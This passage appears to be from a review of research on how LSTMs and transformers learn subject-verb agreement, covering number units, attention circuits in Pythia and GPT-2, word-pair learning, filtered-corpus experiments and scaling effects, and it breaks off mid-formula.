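*Detecting and Exorcising Statistical Demons from Language Models* (2020) trains models with a penalty for assigning high probability to text that follows n-gram statistics, and tests them on grammatical agreement. As an LSTM became worse at predicting such text, it made fewer agreement errors, but the results for GPT-2 were mixed. This is evidence that n-gram knowledge interferes with agreement in the LSTM, but the method changes the whole network, so it does not show where the interference occurs.

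Removing local predictions from the early layers could also do harm. *Negative Pre-activations Differentiate Syntax* (2025) divides Llama 3.1 8B into eight groups of four layers and disturbs 1% of selected neurons in each group. Subject-verb agreement errors rose most when the disturbed neurons were in the early layers. Chang and Bergen found most of the bigram weights in the same region, so a model may need those layers both for word-pair predictions and for the agreement rule that has to override them.

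## How the subject's number reaches the verb inside the network

To choose "are" after "The keys to the cabinet", a network has to store the fact that "keys" is plural, carry it to the position just before the verb, and raise the score of "are" enough to outweigh the frequency of "is" and of the word pair "cabinet is". Researchers have found the parts of LSTMs and transformers that do this by changing a part and checking which verb the network then chooses.

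### Two units that remember the subject

Lakretz, Kruszewski and colleagues (2019), in *The emergence of number and syntax units in LSTM language models*, examined the English LSTM that Gulordava and colleagues had trained, which has 1,300 memory units. They set one unit at a time to zero and retested the network. When a noun stood between subject and verb, zeroing had a large effect for only two units, one only after plural subjects and the other only after singular ones. The table gives the percentage of correct verbs.

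| Words before the verb | Intact network | Without the plural unit | Without the singular unit |
|---|---|---|---|
| The boy | 100 | little change | little change |
| The boy near the cars | 87.2 | little change | 54.2 |
| The boys near the car | 92.0 | 48.0 | little change |
| The boys near Pat | 68.9 | 39.9 | little change |

A name misled the LSTM much more than a common noun did. The small OPT model's lasting error on "Boys that aren't disturbing Natalie suffer" also involved a name.

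An LSTM unit updates its memory C at each word t by the rule

C(t) = f(t) × C(t−1) + i(t) × new value

where f, the forget gate, and i, the input gate, lie between 0 and 1. At "boys", the plural unit's input gate opens and the unit stores the number. During "near the car", f stays close to 1 and i close to 0, so C(t) ≈ C(t−1) and "car" cannot overwrite the stored value. A third unit appears to control these gates. Its activity stays high from the subject to the verb, even across a relative clause, and its connections push the two number units' forget gates towards 1 and their input gates towards 0. This is good evidence that the LSTM tracks something about sentence structure, not just the order of the nouns.

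Many other units encode number but hold it for only a few words. Lakretz and colleagues trained a classifier to recover the subject's number from all units except the two long-range ones. It worked until the second noun, when its answers reversed because these units had switched to the latest noun's number. Ten of them connect to the verb forms in the output layer in the same way as the long-range units. Removing those ten lowered accuracy on easy sentences such as "The boy probably greets".

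The long-range units nearly always held the right number even when the LSTM chose the wrong verb form. Lakretz and colleagues suspect that the short-range units outweighed them, but this was an informal observation, and they left the interaction between the two kinds of unit to later work.

### Two subjects at once

If only a couple of units can carry number past another noun, an LSTM should fail when two subjects need them at the same time. In "The boy that the farmer near the fathers watches knows the daughters", the network has to store the number of "boy" until "knows" and, meanwhile, the number of "farmer" until "watches". The outer subject comes first and occupies the units, so the network should get the inner verb wrong, even though that verb is closer to its subject than the outer verb is to its own.

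Lakretz, Hupkes and colleagues (2020), in *Mechanisms for Handling Nested Dependencies in Neural-Network Language Models and Humans*, confirmed this in an Italian LSTM. When the two subjects differed in number, the network did better than chance on the outer verb and worse than chance on the inner one. Without "near the fathers", the inner subject stands directly before its verb, and the LSTM still made many errors on that verb but did better than chance, presumably because the short-range units helped. It made almost no errors when the same two clauses came one after the other, as in "The boy says that the farmer near the fathers watches".

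The below-chance score on the inner verb suggests that the network was using the outer subject's number. The 61 Italian students who took a similar test also made more errors on the inner verb, but they stayed above chance.

### Two mechanisms in GPT-2

Transformers have no running memory to protect, but they too seem to treat adjacent and separated subjects differently. Finlayson, Shieber and colleagues (2021), in *Causal Analysis of Syntactic Agreement Mechanisms in Neural Language Models*, tested five sizes of GPT-2 on six sentence types, with 300 sentence openings for each. They measured how much a model's choice changes when the subject changes from singular to plural or back:

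total effect = (odds of the right verb after the singular subject) × (odds of the right verb after the plural subject) − 1

If a model gives the correct verb form 50 times the probability of the wrong one after "The author" and 40 times after "The authors", the total effect is 50 × 40 − 1 = 1,999. A constant bias towards one verb form cancels out, as it does in the noun scores of Yu and colleagues.

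Total effects were between 1,000 and 5,000 when the subject came directly before the verb. One or two adverbs between the subject and verb raised the effects, possibly because an adverb such as "gently" signals that a verb is coming. A prepositional phrase or relative clause in the same position lowered them.

Effects did not grow steadily with model size. The two smallest models had the largest effects in sentences with adverbs, and the medium-sized model usually had the largest in sentences with attractor phrases. A larger model can have a smaller effect without making more errors. At odds of 50 to 1, the wrong form adds only about 0.02 to the surprisal of the right one, so widening the margin would barely reduce the training loss. The measure is also an average of ratios, so a few extreme sentences can dominate it.

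To find the neurons responsible for agreement, Finlayson and colleagues left the sentence unchanged but gave one neuron the value it would have had with a subject of the opposite number. When the subject directly preceded the verb, the most influential 5% of neurons in each layer had a growing effect all the way to the last layers. When anything separated the two, even a single adverb, their effect peaked in the first layer and again in the upper-middle layers, then fell to about zero. Transformer-XL showed the same two patterns, but XLNet, which is trained on many different word orders, showed only one.

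The difference makes sense if the model needs attention to carry the subject's number when other words separate the subject from the verb. In "The author laughs", the model predicts the verb at the subject's own position. In "The author near the cars laughs", the number has to move to a later position before the last layers can use it. Finlayson and colleagues also tried to identify the attention heads that move it, but got no consistent results.

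### Measuring a circuit in Pythia

Studies that intervene on a model in this way are still a minority, making up only 19% of the literature Graichen and colleagues reviewed. In the most detailed one for agreement, from October 2026, Yao and colleagues followed a circuit (a small set of components that together carry out the behaviour) through the training of Pythia-1B and ten runs of Pythia-410M.

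They start from pairs such as "The key to the cabinet" (the base) and "The keys to the cabinet" (the source), which differ only in the subject. The agreement gap is the average log-odds of the verb that suits the base:

G = average of ln [P(is) / P(are)]

A model that agrees correctly has a positive gap on the base and a negative one on the source. Two tests then measure how much of this depends on a component:

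necessity = (G on base − G with the component fixed at its average value) / G on base

sufficiency = (G on base − G with the component's value from the source) / (G on base − G on source)

Necessity is 100% if fixing the component removes the model's preference for the right verb entirely. Sufficiency is 100% if changing that component alone has the same effect as changing the subject. In the final Pythia-1B, the gap in log-probability between the right and wrong verbs is 3.48 on the base sentence, so the right verb is about 32 times as likely. Fixing the circuit that Yao and colleagues found lowers the gap to 0.76, a necessity of 78%. Giving the circuit its values from the source sentence lowers the gap to −2.29, compared with −3.48 when the model reads the source sentence itself, a sufficiency of 83%.

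At step 512, the models chose the singular verb whatever the subject, but at step 2,000 their median accuracy was 96.9%. The attention heads changed over the same period. In Pythia-1B, none of the heads that later matter passed on the subject's number to any useful degree at step 256, but two of them did by step 1,000.

### From hundreds of neurons to eighteen

Accuracy was then nearly stable (the median ended at 91.7%), but the components that produced it changed. The table shows this change in Pythia-1B. The second column gives the estimated number of neurons at the subject's position needed to reach 50% on both tests. The other columns give the lower of necessity and sufficiency (in percent) for three attention heads, with layers numbered from 0 to 15.

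| Training step | Subject neurons | Layer 15, head 7 | Layer 15, head 2 | Layer 13, head 7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2,000 | 555 | 49.4 | 30.7 | under 4 |
| 8,000 | 42 | 42.8 | 18.0 | 21.6 |
| 18,000 | 21 | 24.5 | 15.1 | 41.1 |
| 50,000 | 41 | 8.5 | 13.9 | 54.9 |
| 143,000 | 31 | 3.9 | 14.2 | 67.1 |

The neurons that had worked with the layer-15 head gradually switched to working with the layer-13 head. In the 410M models, the number of subject neurons fell from between 345 and 766 at step 2,000 to between 6 and 58 at the end, except in two runs that had sudden setbacks in training. Between step 2,000 and the end of training, the leading head changed in six of the ten runs, and the top three changed in all ten. Yao and colleagues do not know why the circuit keeps shrinking and moving after the models have learned the behaviour.

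For the final Pythia-1B, they reduced the circuit by hand to 18 neurons and one head. It carries out the three steps in order:

- Ten neurons at the subject, in layers 1 to 12, respond strongly to plural nouns. One has an average activation of 3.55 on plural nouns, −0.11 on singular nouns and −0.09 on words that are not nouns.
- Head 7 of layer 13 copies this information to the position before the verb. A single direction among the 256 numbers in the head's output has the same effect on the verb as the whole output, and changing the rest does almost nothing.
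- Eight neurons in the last two layers act on the verb forms. Three raise the correct form and five work against it. Fixing those five at their average values increases the agreement gap by about a quarter.

The circuit also works on sentences that were not used to find it. On 80 sentences from Wikipedia, necessity was 73% and sufficiency 82%, and new nouns and verbs made little difference. However, it is incomplete, because another head and some neurons at the preposition also carry number. The method also involved several judgement calls. The circuit does worst when an adverb follows the second noun, as in "The guard near the doctors often". Sufficiency then drops to 42%, but the model's agreement gap is as large as before, so other components must produce much of that gap.

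Different languages may share the mechanism that carries the subject's number to the verb. Graichen and colleagues describe an experiment by Ferrando and Costa-jussà on Google's Gemma 2B. Shifting the model's internal states for Spanish sentences along a direction taken from English flipped the number of the Spanish verb.

### Is singular the default?

Pythia-1B, then, marks plural nouns and represents singular nouns much like words with no number. Solinsky and Pakhomov found the same in Pythia-70M, Gemma-2-2B and Llama-3.1-8B with a different method. They trained sparse autoencoders, auxiliary networks that rewrite an internal state as a sum of a few vectors, called features, from a long list. Then they looked for features that differ between singular and plural nouns and affect the verb.

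In the word vectors of the three models, all but one of the features that mattered had higher values for plural nouns. The table shows how far the model's verb preferences shift in sentences with a prepositional phrase when the strongest feature is given its value for a subject of the opposite number. A score of 1 would mean a complete shift to the preferences for that subject.

| Model | Plural subject, feature lowered | Singular subject, feature raised |
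|---|---|---|
| Pythia-70M | 0.63 | 0.26 |
| Gemma-2-2B | 0.47 | 0.25 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.33 | 0.67 |

Lowering the plural feature had more effect in the two smaller models, while raising it had more effect in Llama. This difference is weak evidence about whether the models treat singular as the default, since a model that marks only the plural should respond to both changes. The near absence of singular features is better evidence that they do.

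Older results seem to suggest the opposite. Finlayson and colleagues found that GPT-2 always favored the correct verb by a wider margin with plural subjects than with singular ones, and suggested that plural verbs are its default. The English LSTM also did better on "The boys near the car" than on "The boy near the cars". Lakretz and colleagues found the reverse in 20 Italian LSTMs. After they removed a few of the most important units, the models chose the singular verb about 90% of the time when the subject was plural and the attractor singular. The singular attractor could also cause this, but the models were consistently more accurate when the subject was singular and the attractor plural, which supports a singular default.

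Verb frequency probably explains part of the disagreement. English plural forms are very common, which was one reason for choosing Italian. A network can also mark plural nouns and, separately, prefer one verb form.

A model cannot reliably choose the correct English verb form from a plural mark and word frequency alone. "Know" is much more common than "knows", so such a model would write "The athlete know". It also needs a signal that favours singular verbs after an unmarked noun. Solinsky and Pakhomov found a feature in Pythia-70M's output layer that favours singular verbs by default and is suppressed by plural subjects, but they could not tell what activates it. In Pythia-1B, three late neurons promote the correct verb form, one active only after plural subjects and the other two only after singular ones. So the singular, though unmarked on the noun, may have its own signal by the time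 the model chooses the verb.

By the end of training, Pythia-1B has a small overall bias toward the singular. Its agreement gap is 3.61 for singular subjects and 3.35 for plural ones. If a constant preference for the singular adds to the first gap and subtracts from the second, it is half the difference, or 0.13, which changes the odds by 14%.

### Why an attractor can still win

Pythia-1B made slightly more errors at the end of training than at step 2,000, all of them after a noun of the opposite number to the subject, although its average agreement gap rose from 3.21 to 3.48. The wrong verb might win there because a head delivers the number of the wrong noun, because the subject's number arrives too weakly, or because the local prediction is too strong. As in the cabinet example, one can write the log-odds of the right verb as a sum:

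log-odds = subject signal − attractor signal − local prediction

Yao and colleagues changed only the subject between the two sentences of a pair, so the other two terms cancel and their tests measure only the subject signal. When they swapped what the layer-13 head reads from one position at a time, the subject contributed 0.38 to sufficiency, the preposition 0.18 and the second noun 0.02. The second noun, the attractor, was the same in both sentences, so its position would have contributed almost nothing however strongly the head read it. Its low score is therefore not evidence that the head ignores the attractor.

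The most direct evidence that a network can carry the wrong noun's number to the verb comes from Solinsky and Pakhomov. After "The lawyers that the minister", the next verb should be singular, and the word before it also favours the singular. But Pythia-70M copies a "plural verb" feature from "lawyers" to every later position in the clause, apparently regardless of which verb needs it. Removing the feature from the last position eliminated much of the interference. The Italian LSTM's errors on nested sentences had a similar cause. In both cases, the interfering noun is the subject of a later verb, so its number is still needed. "Cabinet" in "The keys to the cabinet" is not the subject of a verb, so the same explanation may not apply.

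The results for GPT-2 suggest that the subject's signal also weakens. A noun phrase between the subject and the verb lowered the margin even when its noun had the same number as the subject and so could not have favoured the wrong verb form. Two adverbs, which separate the subject and verb by just as many words, did not lower it. A noun of the opposite number lowered the margin further, so a weaker signal can explain only part of the drop.

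The main evidence that attraction errors come from an overly strong local prediction is that the English LSTM's long-range units were usually right when its output was wrong. However, Lakretz and colleagues removed the short-range units only in easy sentences, so they did not show that attraction errors would disappear without those units. This is harder to test in transformers, because removing the bigram subnetwork destroys the model's predictions altogether.

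A cleaner experiment would keep "The guard near the" fixed, change only "doctor" to "doctors", and undo that change in one component at a time. If the verb became correct when the layer-13 head's input from the second noun was restored, the head would be passing on the wrong number. If the error remained, it would have to come from the prediction position, where "doctors" is the current word. Adding "often" after "doctors" would separate the second noun from the prediction position, but the known circuit explains least about sentences of that type.

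## Word pairs that help a model learn agreement

A network can only use the subject's number to choose the verb form if it has learned which noun is the subject. Most sentences are little help in learning this, because the subject is usually also the noun nearest the verb. Word pairs can make the subject harder to identify, as in the errors that the small OPT model kept making until the end of training. But word pairs also show which words belong together. In "The dog on the couch barks", someone who knew no grammar could still guess that "barks" goes with "dog", because dogs often bark and couches don't.

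Hobbs and McCoy (2026), in *Collocational bootstrapping*, propose that a learner can use such pairs to learn the agreement rule. The learner first learns that "dog" occurs with "barks" more often than "couch" does. From many similar cases, it learns which position in the sentence usually holds the noun that goes with the verb. It can then make the verb agree with any noun in that position, even one it has never seen with that verb.

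The underlying assumption is not new. *Discovery of Linguistic Relations Using Lexical Attraction* assumes that strongly associated words are likely to be syntactically related, and it measures the association with pointwise mutual information:

PMI(x; y) = log [P(x | y) / P(x)]

This value is high when y makes x much more likely than usual. In the cabinet example, it is ln 20 for "is" after "cabinet" and ln 5 for "are". The difference, ln 4, is how much "cabinet" added in favour of "is". So a strong association can link a verb to the wrong noun. *Linguistic Dependencies and Statistical Dependence* (2021) found that parsers that connected the most strongly associated words did not recover sentence structure well. Hobbs and McCoy's proposal is less demanding because it needs only a tendency across many sentences.

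### An artificial language with ambiguous sentences

To test the idea, Hobbs and McCoy trained small transformers (two layers, 1.6 million parameters) on sentences from an artificial language with 40 nouns and 40 verbs, each in singular and plural. There were four kinds of sentence:

- the singer sings
- the singer by the dancer sings
- by the dancer the singer sings
- by the swimmer the singer by the dancer sings

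The nouns in each training sentence were either all singular or all plural, so a verb that agreed with the subject, the nearest noun or the first noun would always be correct. Each word was a single token, so the networks had no information about the similar spellings of "singer" and "sings".

Hobbs and McCoy varied how predictable the subject was from the verb. Each verb had its own ranking of 30 possible subjects, and the noun at rank r had a probability proportional to 1/r^α. The other ten nouns never appeared in a sentence with that verb, so they could be used for testing. The table shows what the formula gives for 30 nouns.

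| α | Most common subject of a verb (%) | Second most common (%) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3.3 | 3.3 |
| 1 | 25.0 | 12.5 |
| 1.4 | 40.5 | 15.4 |
| 2 | 62.0 | 15.5 |
| 3 | 83.2 | 10.4 |
| Infinite | 100 | 0 |

The proportions in the training text were probably a little less lopsided, because all 12,000 sentences had to be different, so "the singer sings" could appear only once.

The nouns in the prepositional phrases came from the same 30, but with equal probability. At α = 1.4, a verb's most common subject is therefore about 12 times as likely to appear as the subject as in a given prepositional phrase (40.5% against 3.3%). At α = 0, nouns have the same distribution in both positions, so the pairs contain no information about which noun is the subject.

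Training on next-word prediction rewards a network for using this information. At α = 1.4, once the verb's number is known, the subject "singer" predicts "sings" with a probability of about 0.4, whereas a noun in a prepositional phrase only narrows the choice to 30 of the 40 verbs. Finding the subject therefore lowers the surprisal of the verb, even though any noun in the sentence would give its number. But the network does not have to take the number from the subject as well. It could learn to narrow the choice to "sing" or "sings" from "singer" and then use the nearest noun to choose between them, without ever getting the number wrong in training.

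### Three nouns that could control the verb

Each test sentence had two prepositional phrases, one before the subject and one after it, so the verb might agree with any of three nouns. There were four sets of 1,000 minimal pairs. In half of them, the subject had appeared with the verb in training, and in the other half none of the nouns had. Separately, the nouns in the prepositional phrases either matched the subject's number or differed from it. When they differed, a network that followed the first noun or the nearest noun would get every pair wrong.

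Hobbs and McCoy trained ten networks at each of 32 levels of predictability (α from 0 to 3 in steps of 0.1, plus α = ∞). The table summarizes the accuracy they describe.

| Test set, with an example | Low α | α ≈ 1.4 | High α |
|---|---|---|---|
| Familiar pair, numbers match: "Near the fisher the bridger near the miner listens" | About 100% | About 100% | About 100% |
| New pair, numbers match: "Near the crafter the twirler near the singer lassos" | High | High, but starting to fall | Lower |
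| Familiar pair, numbers differ: "By the protectors the trader by the teachers trades" | Poor | High | Close to 100% |
| New pair, numbers differ: "By the climbers the driver by the writers hunts" | Poor | Nearly perfect | Poor |

When subjects were unpredictable, the networks could classify nouns as singular or plural but could not identify which noun the verb should agree with. When subjects were highly predictable, the networks did well on familiar pairs but not on new ones. They seem to have learned that "trader" goes with "trades" without learning that singular nouns take verbs like "trades". High accuracy on familiar pairs with mismatched nouns is therefore weak evidence of a rule, since a lookup table of subjects and verbs could achieve it. The fourth set is the important one, because a network can pass it only by finding the right noun and classifying it as singular or plural.

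BERT also handled new combinations of familiar nouns and verbs in the experiment with controlled verb frequencies, but unlike these networks, it was trained on some sentences that distinguish the subject from the nearest noun. The result is a proof of concept that word pairs can be enough to select the right noun, at least in a language this small. The test is narrow because every sentence had the same structure, so a network could also pass by choosing the second of the three nouns. Hobbs and McCoy did not examine the networks' internal components, so the experiment doesn't show how the networks found the subject.

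Saphra and Lopez (2020), in *LSTMs Compose—and Learn—Bottom-Up*, found a related trade-off with artificial sequences of symbols. They trained LSTMs on a long-distance rule like the one that links "either" to a later "or". The LSTMs learned the rule faster when the symbols in between formed a familiar sequence, but LSTMs trained this way did poorly when the sequence in between was unfamiliar, because they had tied the rule too closely to the familiar sequences.

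### Subjects and verbs in speech to children

Hobbs and McCoy then checked whether children hear subject-verb pairs with a suitable level of predictability. They took 4.7 million utterances from CHILDES, a collection of recorded conversations with children, keeping only speech addressed to children aged up to eight. An automatic parser extracted 2.8 million subject-verb pairs. For the 100 most frequent verbs, they calculated the average share taken by a verb's most common subject, second most common subject and so on, and found the α that best fitted these shares.

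The best-fitting α was 1.43, very close to the value at which the networks did best. By age, it ranged from 1.46 for babies under one down to 1.23–1.28 for children over five. Hobbs and McCoy do not draw strong conclusions from the match because the artificial language differs from real speech in many ways. It has a tiny vocabulary, far more prepositional phrases before the verb, and no verbs such as "barked" that have the same form after every subject. They also point out that both children and networks trained on speech to children make attraction errors, so a favourable α does not guarantee that a learner masters the rule.

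Another problem is that α measures how uneven the distribution of a verb's subjects is, not whether the most common subject is specific to that verb. Each verb in the artificial language has a different most common subject, but in speech to children, the most common subject of many verbs is probably a pronoun such as "you" or "I". The parser's subject label covers these pronouns, and Hobbs and McCoy do not mention removing them. If "you" were the subject of every verb 35% of the time (an invented figure), the distribution would be uneven, but the mutual information between "you" and any verb would be zero, so the pair would give no information about which noun a verb belongs with. Measuring mutual information would test the hypothesis more directly.

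### Small words as local signs of structure

Local patterns can also help without linking particular nouns to particular verbs. Function words such as "the", "of" and "is" are frequent and tend to appear in particular kinds of phrase. In "The keys to the cabinet", "to" signals that "cabinet" is inside a prepositional phrase and so is not the subject.

Yang, Getz and Wilcox (2026), in *Function Words as Statistical Cues for Language Learning*, tested how much function words help a model learn. They altered these words throughout the English Wikipedia text, trained a GPT-2-type model on each version, and altered the BLiMP test sentences in the same way. The table gives accuracy on subject-verb agreement, averaged over three runs.

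| Function words in the training text | Agreement accuracy (%) |
|---|---|
| Ordinary English (116 words) | 68.5 |
| Moved next to the word they depend on | 67.1 |
| About 1,200 invented words, ten for each original | 65.6 |
| Only five words, one for each category | 58.9 |
| Chosen according to the next word | 56.2 |
| Shuffled at random | 56.0 |
| Removed | 54.0 |

When the next word determined the function word, adjacent pairs became more regular, but the function word no longer indicated what kind of phrase it was in. A 5-gram model's overall score rose slightly, from 55.5% to 56.1%, while the transformer's fell from 72.7% to 67.4%. Regular word pairs therefore did not help the transformer unless they were also linked to sentence structure.

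Yang, Getz and Wilcox conclude that function words work best when they are frequent but still varied, which resembles the middle range that Hobbs and McCoy found for subjects and verbs. Agreement is not a clean example of this, because the five-word version replaced every determiner with "the" and every auxiliary with "will". That erased the difference between "this" and "these" and between "is" and "are", so the model lost much of its evidence about which nouns were plural. This loss may explain the fall to 58.9% better than the lack of variety does.

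### Learning a construction from text without it

A model that learned agreement only by memorizing word sequences should fail on constructions absent from its training text. Patil's (2024) master's thesis, *Language Models can Generalize from Indirect Evidence*, part of a larger joint project, tests this with Filtered Corpus Training. The method removes every sentence that contains a particular construction, trains a new model on the rest and compares its accuracy with that of a model trained on the full text. Without direct examples of the construction, the new model has to infer what is grammatical from indirect evidence in the remaining sentences.

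For sentences like "A sketch of lights doesn't appear", the filter removes examples in which a prepositional phrase modifies the subject. The training data still includes verbs next to their subjects, and prepositional phrases in other places, but never the two together. In the thesis's illustration of the method, accuracy on this construction falls from 81.3% to 74.2%. For simpler agreement, as in "The dress crumples", the filter removes the construction only when it contains words that appear in BLiMP, which tests whether the model extends the rule to those words.

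Patil trained LSTMs and transformers of similar size with 15 such filters, which together cover 31 of the 67 BLiMP sets. Filtering lowered overall accuracy only slightly. The transformers predicted ordinary text better than the LSTMs, but the two did equally well on grammar. In an earlier experiment that Patil describes, Jaap Jumelet and colleagues removed words such as "ever" from one type of context at a time. Recurrent networks could generally extend the use of these words to the missing context, so they had not simply memorized which words occur near "ever".

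These results count against pure n-gram learning but do not rule out a role for n-grams. After filtering, a 5-gram model has to back off from "sketch of lights" to "lights", which favours the wrong verb. A network that chose the verb to match the previous word would make the same mistake. But on BLiMP sets where familiar word pairs favour the right answer, a high score after filtering is weak evidence that the network learned a rule, because removing a construction leaves many of those pairs elsewhere in the text.

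Yang, Bisazza and colleagues (2026), in *A Unified Assessment of the Poverty of the Stimulus Argument for Neural Language Models*, trained 5-gram models, LSTMs and transformers on filtered text. They did not test verb agreement, but one of their tests is similar. In "The boy said the girl likes herself", the pronoun must match "girl", not "boy". The filter removed sentences with a pronoun like "herself" and more than one noun it might refer to. With 50 million words of filtered text, most of it transcribed speech, the 5-gram model scored 43.1%, the LSTM 55.4% and the transformer 65.1%. The transformer had improved from 52.8% at 10 million words, but the 5-gram model had not improved.

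On a different rule, which allows "When do you wanna laugh?" but not "Who do you wanna laugh?", the 5-gram model scored 74.6% after the same training. Its score fell to 5.8% when it was trained on a version of the text that included direct evidence for other constructions, which made up less than 0.3% of the sentences. Such a large change shows that the score reflects accidental differences in word counts rather than knowledge of the rule.

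### Which sentences provide the indirect evidence

Filtering experiments show that a model can learn without direct evidence, but they don't identify what it learns from instead. Dai, Zhou and colleagues (2026) looked for those sentences in *Where's the Indirect Evidence?* They trained transformers with 67 million parameters on the same Wikipedia text as Patil and estimated how much each training sentence contributed to the models' preference for grammatical sentences. For each of Patil's 15 phenomena, they set aside the direct evidence, removed the 60,000 most influential remaining sentences (about 2.5% of the text) and retrained the model.

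When Dai and colleagues removed the influential sentences, accuracy fell further than when they removed random sentences of similar length and word frequency. This held for all 15 phenomena and all five sets of starting weights, and the median extra loss was about 12 points. Removing the 60,000 sentences whose words most resembled those in the test lowered accuracy less, so shared vocabulary does not explain the effect. Shared structure is a better explanation, because where they could measure it, the influential sentences met the filter's structural conditions at a median of 4.7 times the rate of random ones. For example, one useful sentence for a test on "those" and a following noun was "It is not positioned to compete with those products", which has the right structure but a noun that is not in the test.

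Direct evidence, meaning sentences that contain the construction itself, was most important for agreement across a prepositional phrase. It made up 34.1% of the 60,000 most influential sentences for that construction, compared with less than 19% for every other phenomenon.

Dai and colleagues did not check by hand how many direct examples the filters had missed, and their comparison of vocabulary does not test whether particular subject-verb pairs help. *Can Language Models Induce Grammatical Knowledge from Indirect Evidence?* (2024), which they cite, found only weak generalization from indirect evidence. Some of the knowledge their models acquired was fragile. The models scored 82% on sentences that test the word "only", but removing the influential sentences lowered the score by 42 points more than removing random ones did.

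## What architecture, model size and amount of text change

Other studies have varied the type of network, the number of parameters or the amount of training text. Results from around 2020 suggested that ordinary language models would need an impractical amount of text to match people on agreement. Transformers have since passed the human level on some constructions, but extra size has not helped equally on all constructions.

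### LSTMs against transformers

In *The Importance of Being Recurrent for Modeling Hierarchical Structure*, Tran, Bisazza and Monz (2018) found that an LSTM coped better with distant subjects than a transformer, although a transformer can draw directly on every earlier word. They trained both networks on a tenth of the Wikipedia sentences that Linzen and colleagues had collected, after trying many settings for each. The LSTM chose the right verb form more often, and its lead grew with the distance between subject and verb and with the number of attractors. The same happened when they trained the networks only to predict whether the verb would be singular or plural.

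Marvin and Linzen cited this comparison as evidence that perplexity hides agreement errors, since the transformer made three times as many errors as the LSTM despite slightly better perplexity. However, the final version of the cited paper gives the LSTM the better perplexity, 67.06 against 69.14. Their general point still holds, because that gap is only 0.03 nats per word, far too small to suggest a large difference in agreement errors.

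Tran and colleagues suggest that an LSTM learns the structure of text because it has to compress the text into a fixed-size memory. Some attention heads in the transformer's upper layers often gave the subject more weight than any other word, but they did so less often when the subject was further away. The transformers had at most four layers and were trained on roughly 135,000 sentences, so the result may not apply to larger transformers.

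Hu, Gauthier and colleagues (2020) varied both architecture and amount of text in *A Systematic Assessment of Syntactic Generalization in Neural Language Models*. They trained an ordinary LSTM, an LSTM variant designed to favour nested phrases, GPT-2, and a recurrent neural network grammar (RNNG). The training sets contained 1, 5, 14 or 42 million tokens of newspaper text. An RNNG generates a sentence together with its grammatical structure, so it has to learn from sentences that a parser has already analysed.

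The researchers tested the models on grammar with 34 tests, three of them on subject-verb agreement. Most tests required a model to get several surprisal comparisons right at once, so random guessing would score only about 25%. The researchers designed most of the tests so that a 5-gram model could not beat chance, and their own 5-gram model scored barely above it.

Architecture affected grammar scores more than the amount of text did. The RNNG matched a model trained without grammatical supervision on about 100 times as much text. The RNNG did better on grammar than the ordinary LSTM, although its perplexity was worse at every corpus size (69.57 against 57.09 on the largest). Knowledge of sentence structure evidently helped on the grammar tests without improving average word prediction, which depends mostly on local word statistics.

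The amount of text clearly mattered only for agreement, where models trained on a million tokens did poorly. Hu and colleagues tested a 42-fold increase in text, so their overall ranking of architecture and amount of text might not hold for a thousandfold increase.

GPT-2's vocabulary also gave it an advantage, separate from its architecture. When Hu and colleagues trained GPT-2 on 14 or 42 million tokens, it scored about as well as the published GPT-2, which had learned from over 100 times as much text. Their versions used the published model's vocabulary of word pieces, which came from that larger text. When they trained GPT-2 on whole words instead, its perplexity was still good but its grammar scores fell sharply.

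These are differences in what networks have learned by the end of training. Early in training, transformers, Mamba and RWKV all follow n-gram statistics in the same order.

### Layers, heads and simple English

Wilson, Zhou and Frank (2023), in *Subject-verb agreement with Seq2Seq transformers*, enlarged one architecture, Google's T5, part by part. T5 has an encoder, which processes the whole input, and a decoder, which produces the output one token at a time. The researchers trained each model further to change sentences from the past tense to the present, for example from "The professor liked the dean" to "The professor likes the dean". "Liked" is the same for singular and plural subjects, so the model has to find the verb's number elsewhere in the sentence. None of the 1,098 examples had a noun between subject and verb, so they fit both the agreement rule and a rule of matching the nearest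 noun.

In 19 models with 16 million to 364 million parameters, errors fell as the number of layers and attention heads rose. Wilson and colleagues estimate that the log-odds of an error fell by 0.095 per encoder layer and 0.101 per decoder layer. This if anything favours the decoder, so their conclusion that encoder layers help slightly more is doubtful.

Larger models improved mainly on sentences with singular subjects, since even the smallest made few errors with plural ones. The training examples do not explain this bias toward plural verbs, since 89% of their subjects were singular. Wilson and colleagues suggest that the models may fall back on the plural, the verb form without an ending, when the evidence about number conflicts. They also suspect that the test itself contributed, because T5 splits some singular verbs into two tokens, such as "like" and "s", and they forced every model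 to produce "like" first.

Wilson and colleagues also tested 13 models with 63 million parameters each, trained on between a million and a billion words. More text reduced errors overall, but for models trained on simple English (speech to children or the Simple English edition of Wikipedia), it increased errors on sentences with a singular subject and a plural noun before the verb. The researchers suggest that these models adapted too closely to simple sentences. Simple text probably also has fewer sentences in which the subject and the nearest noun differ in number, so training on it would do less to correct a model that matches the verb to the nearest noun, but the researchers did not count such sentences.

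In all 32 models, a noun directly before the verb caused more errors than a noun closer to the verb in the structure of the sentence. This is the opposite of the human pattern, and it persisted in larger models.

### 125 LSTMs and a forecast

van Schijndel, Mueller and Linzen (2019), in *Quantity doesn’t buy quality syntax with neural language models*, asked whether an LSTM would overcome its agreement errors if it were simply larger or had more text. They trained LSTMs with 100, 200, 400, 800 and 1,600 units per layer on 2, 10, 20, 40 and 80 million words of Wikipedia. They repeated each combination on five different portions of the text, for a total of 125 models. For the tests they used the sentences of Marvin and Linzen but replaced the verbs with "is/are", "was/were" and "has/have", so that even the smallest corpus would contain plenty of examples of both forms.

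The table gives the Bayes factor for each increase in size. The Bayes factor measures how much better the results fit a real difference than no difference. A value above 10 is strong evidence of a difference, and a value below 1 favours no difference.

| More text (words) | Bayes factor | More units per layer | Bayes factor |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 to 10 million | 5,508.8 | 100 to 200 | 768.5 |
| 10 to 20 million | 0.1 | 200 to 400 | 63.5 |
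| 20 to 40 million | 12.9 | 400 to 800 | 0.2 |
| 40 to 80 million | 0.2 | 800 to 1,600 | 0.1 |

These are averages, and accuracy differed a great deal between constructions. When the subject came directly before the verb, models trained on 10 million words or more were right over 99% of the time. When a prepositional phrase or subject relative clause separated the two, accuracy kept rising with more text. With an object relative clause in between, it levelled off at around 80%, or around 70% if the clause had no "that".

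The LSTMs also did poorly on "The authors laugh and have books", although this sentence has no noun between the subject and the second verb. Larger models trained on more text did better when the first verb phrase was longer, as in "The authors know many different languages and have books". More text improved accuracy on the longer version, but text beyond 10 million words did not improve it on the shorter one. A model that had learned the general rule should be at least as accurate on the shorter sentence.

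The researchers then estimated how much text an LSTM would need to match people. They assumed that every doubling of the text removes the same fraction r of the remaining errors. If the error rate is E₀ with N₀ words, then after k doublings

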